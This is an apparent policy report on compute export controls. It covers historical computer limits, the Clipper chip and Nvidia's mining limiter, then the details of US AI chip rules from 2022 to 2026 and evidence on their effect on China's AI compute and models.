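Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by linking many small ones. In *Export Controls* (2000) the GAO called the whole system ineffective for this reason. People had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the limit for a single computer was 28,000.

However, a cluster could not always replace an integrated machine. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told the GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues had found that the networks in most workstation clusters were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as analysing many separate images, but badly on weather prediction, where processors have to keep exchanging results.

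The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. The old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had begun to do in large quantities for sound and video, so it could overstate a computer's scientific power by as much as a factor of two. The new formula counted only 64-bit floating-point operations, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others.

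The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second, adjusted for processor type). A vector supercomputer reached it at about 0.83 trillion unweighted operations a second, and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. The bureau set the limit in recognition of what Chinese clusters could already do.

Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. After the change, 28 of them would no longer need a licence, according to the GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The GAO could not determine why officials had chosen a threshold of 0.75, because nobody had documented how they reached it.

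### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It was meant to control what owners could do with a computer, rather than who could have one, as export limits did. The National Security Agency had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls while leaving investigators a way to listen.

Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block of data called the law enforcement access field. The field contained the chip's serial number and the key for that call, both encrypted. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, ask the agencies for the two halves of the chip's key, and use them to decrypt the call.

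In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the Clipper chip. The chip sent a block of data that let the government recover the encryption key, and the receiving chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to decide whether the block was genuine. There are 65,536 possible checksums, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed, typically in less than an hour. Two users could then use the chip's strong encryption without giving the government access. The delay made this method impractical for live telephone calls, but not for e-mail or stored files.

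The lack of customers probably did more damage to the plan than the embarrassing flaw. Use of the chip was voluntary, and people who wanted privacy could already get free encryption software such as PGP, for which no agency held the keys. Foreign companies had even less reason to want a chip that the US government could unlock. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed the plan once they had heard what it was. AT&T sold a telephone device containing the chip, but its main customer was the US government, which bought about 9,000. The plan was effectively over by 1996.

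### Nvidia's mining limiter

Early in 2021, gamers could hardly find a graphics card, because miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying them up. Nvidia designed its next card, the RTX 3060, to recognise Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, without affecting other uses. The company described the limit as a secure arrangement between the chip, its firmware and the driver, the software through which a computer controls the card.

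The card went on sale on 25 February. By the middle of March many owners could mine Ethereum at full speed despite its limiter, and Nvidia admitted that its own mistake had caused this. From May it sold several models with a new version of the limiter. Miners had reached about 70% of the cards' normal speed by August, and full speed on most models by May 2022. A few months before that, hackers who had stolen internal data from Nvidia had demanded that the company remove the limiter. The limiter lost its purpose when Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

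Nvidia's mining limiter is weak evidence about how well a determined engineering effort could protect a chip. Nvidia wanted to keep gamers happy and sell miners a separate line of products, so it could tolerate some people bypassing the limiter. The case is more informative about incentives, because every owner who got past the limiter immediately earned more money, and a method that worked for one person could spread to everyone else as a download.

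### What carries over to AI chips

The earlier controls failed even though the industry was concentrated. In 1995 almost all the processors used in parallel computers came from American companies or their licensees, but they were sold through too many dealers for anyone to track. The Clipper chip and the RTX 3060 each came from a single designer. Concentration lets a government or company decide what goes into a chip, and perhaps who buys it first, but gives them much less control over what happens to the chip afterwards. AI chips also pass through resellers.

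Controlling chips rather than whole computers makes substitution harder. India could build supercomputers under the old rules because it could still buy good processors. A country that cannot buy advanced AI chips has to replace both the processor and the supply chain behind it.

AI chips look harder to track than the computers of the 1990s because there are far more of them. If vendors struggled to track several thousand machines, they will not find it easy to track chips with the combined power of 15 million H100s. But most of those chips are in large data centres, so a regulator might do better to track the buildings. Export rules have also caught another consumer product, the RTX 4090 gaming card, as they once did the G4.

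Buyers can still get around a limit on individual chips by combining many that fall below it, as people did with workstations. But training a frontier model is more like predicting the weather than analysing separate images, so the chips also need fast connections between them, which makes the limit harder to evade. Networks are far better than in 1995, so using a cluster of weaker chips is less of a handicap than it was.

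The choice of measure also matters. The 2006 formula ignored operations on short numbers because they were a poor guide to performance in scientific computing, but modern AI depends on them. An H100 can do roughly 30 times as many 8-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones, so counting only 64-bit operations would greatly understate its performance on AI. The present US chip thresholds count short operations again, weighted by their length. If AI developers change the way they calculate, officials may have to revise the measure as well as the threshold. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least every twelve months, which would be difficult with a compulsory six-month wait.

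Potential buyers of the Clipper chip could use free encryption software instead, but software can't replace an AI chip. Customers who need the most powerful chips may therefore accept features they dislike, at least until a competitor offers similar chips without them. Proposals for on-chip licensing rely on customers accepting such features. The licensing would also need much stronger protection than the mining limiter had, because the owner trying to bypass it might be a government rather than someone with a few gaming cards.

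## Legal texts: which chips and data centres the US rules cover

The old export limits on computers were based on one number, a machine's theoretical speed. The US chip rules introduced in October 2022 used two. Four years later, an exporter may also have to know the chip's area and memory bandwidth, where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, and who rents the chip from the customer. Most of these additions closed a gap in an earlier version, and most made the rules harder to apply.

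### The 2022 test and the chips that passed under it

The US Commerce Department's list of controlled goods gives each kind of product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created ECCN 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The rule required sellers to get a licence to send either to China. Most applications faced a "presumption of denial", meaning officials refuse unless they see a strong reason not to. The bureau justified the controls by citing China's use of AI and supercomputers for surveillance and for military purposes, such as designing nuclear weapons.

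A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to at least 4,800.
- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting working memory, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) sets out.

Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Officials seem to have set the thresholds to cover this chip. The condition on links limited the rule to chips suited to training large models and excluded fast chips that people use on their own, including gaming cards.

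A lower tier covered chips with 8 trillion operations a second or links of 150 gigabytes a second, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*. These chips needed a licence only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing either one, and it chose to slow the links. The A800, made for the Chinese market, was an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400. Both kept the full AI speed of the originals. Slower links lengthen training, but programmers can avoid part of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. Selling these chips was legal because they were within the published limits.

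### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote 3A090. The new version ignores the links and uses total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

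The TPP formula includes a 2 because engineers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets already include it, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The rule disregards the doubled speed that many data sheets also advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. The area includes only circuits with the three-dimensional transistors that chipmakers have used since roughly the 16-nanometre generation.

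Entry 3A090 now has two paragraphs for processors, 3A090.a for the most powerful and 3A090.b for the next tier. Export Compliance Daily gives the limits for 3A090.b.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

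The A100 again sits just above the line, with a TPP of 4,992 and a density of 6.0. The performance density measure is meant to stop companies from splitting a powerful design into small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, that a buyer could join up again. A small chip made with the same technology has a lower TPP but about the same density, so the second measure still covers it. The bureau explained that chips below the 2022 limits had remained useful for training AI with military applications.

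The next table works out both tests for six Nvidia products, using the company's published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | covered | covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | not covered | covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | covered | covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | not covered | covered |
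| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | not covered | not covered |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 64 | not covered | covered, with an exception |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 1% below the limit of 2,400. At that TPP, the density must also stay under 3.2, so the chip's area must be more than 2,368 / 3.2 = 740 square millimetres. The H20 meets this requirement by using the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with most of its calculating speed switched off. Using that much silicon for a slow chip is expensive, so the density test did impose a cost. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100.

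But neither formula accounts for memory. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100, and its links to other chips are as fast as the H100's. When a language model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, so TPP greatly understates how well the H20 runs models. In April 2025 the US government wrote to Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and link speeds. A letter like this is much quicker to issue than a new rule, but it makes the published thresholds a less reliable guide to what a company may sell.

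### Why the rule caught a gaming card

The RTX 4090 has the same type of matrix-calculating circuits as Nvidia's data-centre chips. Games use them to sharpen images and generate extra frames. With these circuits, the card can perform 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285, higher than the A100's. The 2022 test did not cover the card because its links were far too slow. The bureau later dropped the condition on links to cover the A800 and H800, which brought the RTX 4090 under the rules as well.

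The rules treat such cards more leniently than data-centre chips. If a manufacturer does not design or market a chip for data centres, 3A090 applies only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. To sell a chip that meets this threshold, the seller can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which it tells the bureau about a planned sale to China or another embargoed country and waits up to 25 days for objections. Nvidia avoided even this notification step by releasing the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower card for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

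The exception reduces the burden on gamers, but officials can no longer classify a chip from its measurements alone. They also have to judge what its maker intended it for, and a buyer may use it for something else. The limit of 4,800 is fixed while graphics cards keep improving, as desktop computers did in the 1990s, and the RTX 5090 of 2025 has a TPP of about 6,700.

### From one country to a company's headquarters

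The 2022 chip controls applied to China. A Chinese company could still buy the chips for a subsidiary outside China, and a dealer in a third country could resell them. In 2023 the bureau extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, with a presumption of approval for most of them. It kept the presumption of denial for Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

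The bureau now also requires a licence for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company receives the chips. Exporters therefore have to check who owns the buyer as well as the delivery address.

Companies had already complained about complexity after the first rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 relevant comments on 78 topics. One commenter said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and that other firms would either break it by accident or give up legal sales. The bureau disagreed, but said it was simplifying the text. The new 3A090 simplified the calculation, and specific entries in nine ECCNs replaced a vague reference to any other product with similar performance. However, the rules on who may buy a chip became more complicated.

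Later rules moved up the supply chain. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory as 3A090.c, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Otherwise, a country that could make processors but not this memory could buy the memory. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging firms, which may not know a chip's designer well, to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. They can do so by showing, for example, that the designer has US approval or that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. A transistor count is a poor measure of AI performance, but a packaging firm can estimate it without relying on the customer's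 description.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination and the buyer.

Eighteen close allies could import chips with few restrictions. Embargoed countries such as China remained barred from importing them. For most of the rest, the rule set a quota of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the quota. Companies that met security requirements could apply for "validated end user" status, which let them buy much larger amounts. A version of this status already existed by October 2024,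 when Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported on a new authorisation that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, if their host government also gave security assurances.

The rule was also the first to control finished models, through a new entry called 4E091. It covered the weights (parameters) of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them.

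Quotas can limit how much compute a country accumulates, which a test of individual chips cannot do. But someone has to add up every exporter's sales to each country, and even friendly governments disliked being in the middle tier. Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect in May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

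The text of the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, which caused confusion about older requirements. The rule had moved the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned companies from one section of the regulations to another (Holland & Knight, 2026), so exporters asked whether the announcement had suspended that requirement too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) answered at the end of May 2026 that it had not. In practice, exporters needed to keep applying for licences to sell to these companies anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A year of doubt about a requirement that had existed since 2023 is a fairly clear drawback of amending the rules so often.

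### The H200 policy of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls for the first time. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau, but left 3A090 and the licence requirement unchanged. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

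Both chips that the bureau gives as examples fall within these limits. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 (15,832) and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so it only just qualifies. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000. The bandwidth limit corrects the omission that made the H20 look weaker than it was, but it adds another number to check.

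An applicant must also meet several conditions that have little to do with the chip's design:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- The total TPP exported to China and Macau stays within 50% of the TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment in the United States before export.
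- The chips are not for military users, and the customer has procedures to keep such users from reaching the chips remotely.

Under the 50% condition, the maximum number of chips that can be exported to China grows with American sales. If US customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. The limit therefore protects the American lead in that chip but sets no fixed ceiling on Chinese compute.

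The customer-identity checks are more demanding than the older rules on shipments. The applicant must give the bureau a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Cloud providers may not transfer model weights trained with the chips to users not listed in the licence application unless the bureau agrees. Officials in Washington will find it hard to check whether providers comply once the chips are in China.

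The bureau expected these changes to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate seems very low for a form that requires evidence about foundry capacity and the customer's own customers.

The policy also has an odd geographical effect. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s shipped from the United States to a data centre in China, but the presumption of denial still applies if it wants them for a data centre in Malaysia.

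### Remote access: the rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy AI chips could often rent them abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an opinion that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. Export law covers goods, software and technology that cross a border. The bureau concluded that providing computing capacity was not an export, because a customer who uses a distant computer receives only the results.

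The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gets around this without redefining an export. It controls the chips according to how the data centre will use them. A company needs a licence to export the chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Officials review applications case by case. The stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

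Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758.

Just over four of Nvidia's GB200 racks, or about 300 GPUs, would be enough to reach the legal limit. Fewer GPUs will be needed as newer chips have a higher TPP.

With 8-bit numbers, hardware at the threshold can do 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than two years even at peak speed. The threshold is therefore quite strict for frontier training, but it leaves more room for small specialised models. With 16-bit numbers, the same hardware could do 10²³ operations, more than it took to train AlphaFold 2, in less than two days.

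The rule adds up the TPP of "linked data centres", so a data-centre company cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing its chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies, and it is unclear when software coordinating those chips would make the sites "linked".

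The licence requirement can also arise long after the original sale. Suppose a Japanese company buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and later wants to rent half of them to a Chinese firm. The change of use needs a licence, and it still would if the company had sold the chips to a new owner who had no part in the original export. The requirement also applies to foreign-made servers that contain US-made chips, without the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content.

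Data centres that already provided this much compute to such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or they risk being unable to import more chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's statements about whether these earlier arrangements were legal are open to challenge. Many operators presumably relied on the bureau's own published opinions.

### Knowing the customer

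The new control depends on what the parties know about the data centre's customers. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot safely ignore obvious signs. The bureau expects data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and to check for any direct or indirect ownership from China or the other listed countries.

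A cloud company therefore has to check who ultimately owns a customer and who uses the computing time, as well as the account holder's name and address. A customer registered in Singapore may belong to a holding company elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The customer may also resell computing time, and the rule covers indirect access. The cloud company has to rely on company records and the customer's own answers for this information.

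"Commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts people see on shopping sites and social media, are exempt. The bureau considers them less dangerous, and they are a large and fairly ordinary use of AI chips. However, a company can train recommenders and language models on the same hardware, so the operator may need to know what the customer is doing as well as who it is. A limit based only on TPP would not require this, and customers have good commercial reasons to keep their work secret.

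The rule has another gap, at least on a plain reading. The licence applies to chips that leave the United States, or that change owner or use abroad. A data centre in Texas that rents chips to a Chinese company does not export them, so the earlier carve-out for cloud computing appears to still apply. Wiley also concludes that the rule narrows the carve-out but does not abolish it.

The rule's complexity already causes misunderstandings. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule runs to 132 pages and describes it as restricting sales to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. But the Federal Register text covers data centres "wherever located", and whether the restriction applies depends on where the customer is headquartered.

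### Five more countries and the end of the control on weights

The November rule also requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other senior officials. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without one of these licences, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The American company would still need a licence under the remote-access control if it knew it would provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese firms.

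This is simpler than the Diffusion Rule, since nobody has to keep a running total for each country. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which may make the five governments less willing to help with enforcement. The bureau has threatened to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

Finally, the rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the control on model weights, so the US rules again concentrate on hardware. Under 4E091, a company that trained a closed model using 10²⁶ operations or more would have needed permission to send its weights to many countries. The main remaining restriction of this kind is the condition in the January 2026 policy, which applies only to models trained on chips that China bought under one of those licences.

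## Observation: what chip controls have done to AI development in China

Four years after the first US chip rule, China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, and its best models are several months behind. Researchers have measured both gaps reasonably well, but it is much harder to say how much of either gap the controls caused.

### A natural experiment without a control group

In a natural experiment, a policy affects one group but not a similar one, so the second group shows what would have happened without the policy. Chip controls on China offer no such comparison, because no otherwise similar country could buy all the chips it wanted. Researchers can only compare China with the United States or with its own past, and both differ from present-day China in more than their access to chips.

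Brookings, a Washington think tank, says that both export controls and limited capital restrict Chinese labs' access to compute. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in one year. Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even without export controls.

Chinese labs can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals are catching up quickly this way, without permission. Anthropic competes with these companies and was asking for tighter controls, so it is not a neutral source. But if the complaint is right, the capability gap understates the effect of the chip shortage.

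The controls have also kept changing. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. They could rent better chips abroad until November 2026, and some obtained smuggled ones. The data therefore reflect four years of partial controls and can't show what a complete ban would do.

### The compute gap

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the compute at one of China's largest AI sites from satellite photographs. The two Epoch AI researchers counted the cooling units on each building to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They left out one group of buildings because it had too little cooling for AI servers. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which of the other buildings were running.

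They then assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with chips it sold about four months earlier. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Two weeks later, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page put that site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%, and to less than 10% even at the top of the confidence interval.

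Horinger does not seem to be short of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page, the site's computers use 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That power use per H100-equivalent is roughly three times the world average at the start of 2026. China can supply the electricity to run inefficient chips if it can get enough of them.

One site is a poor guide to a whole country, although Cottier and Bye found only two others in China likely to match or slightly exceed it. National totals are less certain:

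- In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), the writer Dan Wang gives the United States roughly seven times China's compute.
- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at 9 to 1.
- The Carnegie Endowment (2026) places almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters on American soil in May 2025.

The gap in total data-centre capacity is much smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Many of these data centres are not used for AI, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that China has a greater shortage of good chips than of buildings and power.

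All of these totals could be very inaccurate. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government lacks the customer data to know how China uses compute. Counting chips by location also leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### What limits Huawei's output

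Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The full report from Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

Other estimates are similar or lower. The Hudson Institute cites one from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1–2% of American production. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expects Huawei to fall from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Both institutes favour strict controls. Epoch AI doesn't campaign for them, and even at the extremes of its range, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

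Controls on chipmaking machines are one reason. China can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so its leading foundry, SMIC, has to use older machines that work with longer wavelengths of light. To draw very fine patterns, it exposes the same layer several times, which is slow and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to.

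Huawei could make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, but one defect can ruin a piece, and a larger piece is more likely to have one. In a simple model,

share of working pieces = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²).

If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, then at the same density of defects only about 35% of 400-square-millimetre pieces would work, and about 18% of pieces the size of those in the 910C (665 square millimetres). Huawei shrank the pieces in its newest chip, the Ascend 950, to roughly 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks it probably did so to increase the share that work. The Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

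The other reason, and for now the more important one, is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies bought some 13 million stacks of it in the last months before the US controls on memory took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of this year's production shows how few of Huawei's chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
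| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Foreign manufacturing also helped with the processors. In 2024, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company despite the controls.

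Epoch AI also works out what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. The gap with Nvidia is then the product of two ratios:

gap in compute = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory.

In 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or almost 200. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should have narrowed the first ratio to 11, but Nvidia's better processors will have widened the second to 9, leaving a gap of about 100 times. More memory therefore won't be enough unless SMIC also gets better machines or Huawei finds a way to do without them. Huawei plans to stack processor layers, but not in its AI chips until 2030.

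These forecasts depend on factories that are still expanding, and Huawei's plans may change. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a large supply by today's standards, though still less than Nvidia's output this year.

### How far behind are the models?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States because the best open-weight model is now Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between a closed model first matching each open-weight model's score on a common index and the public release of that open-weight model's weights.

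Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. This kind of lag depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day and drops when the next model appears.

Estimates of the average gap between open-weight and closed models are steadier. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier measurement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

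The gap looks wider on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained their models on public questions, or at least tuned them for similar ones, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months.

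Even the longer estimates are short for such a large difference in compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a country with one eighth of the compute should be about log(8)/log(3) = 1.9 years behind. If methods improve tenfold a year, it should still be about 11 months behind. But no lab trains a model on a whole country's chips, and American companies use a large share of theirs to serve customers. Chinese labs can also learn from published research and from the answers of American models.

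Raschka's results don't show Chinese models falling further behind as export controls tightened. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and K3's successor was 64 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December 2026, although Amazon isn't subject to the controls. Access to chips is evidently only part of what decides who is ahead.

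### What DeepSeek did and did not show

DeepSeek's R1 became the best-known argument against the controls because it showed that a skilled team could get close to the frontier with a modest number of chips. The company had trained R1's base model, V3, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. It put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, far less than most people thought a model of this quality required.

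DeepSeek used the H800, an Nvidia chip with the full AI speed of the H100, so its result did not show that a team could manage without American chips. The $5.6 million figure left out the cost of buying the hardware, paying the staff and running earlier experiments. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 1,000 GPUs by 2019 and spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. Only four other companies in China had that many chips at the time. DeepSeek is therefore better evidence of what an unusually well-supplied company could do under early, leaky controls than of what a typical Chinese lab can do today.

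DeepSeek's next step is evidence for the other side. According to Epoch AI's report on Huawei, the company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software was a large part of the problem. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

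Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, developers can now train a large model on Chinese hardware, though doing so may still be slower and more expensive.

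### What Chinese companies say about the shortage

IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. This is some evidence that Chinese labs are not mainly short of capital, at least those with a rich parent. By contrast, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* (2025) reports Huawei's claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the US restrictions. Huawei sells an alternative to the banned chips, so it has an obvious reason to say this.

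A year later, Huawei put off selling AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

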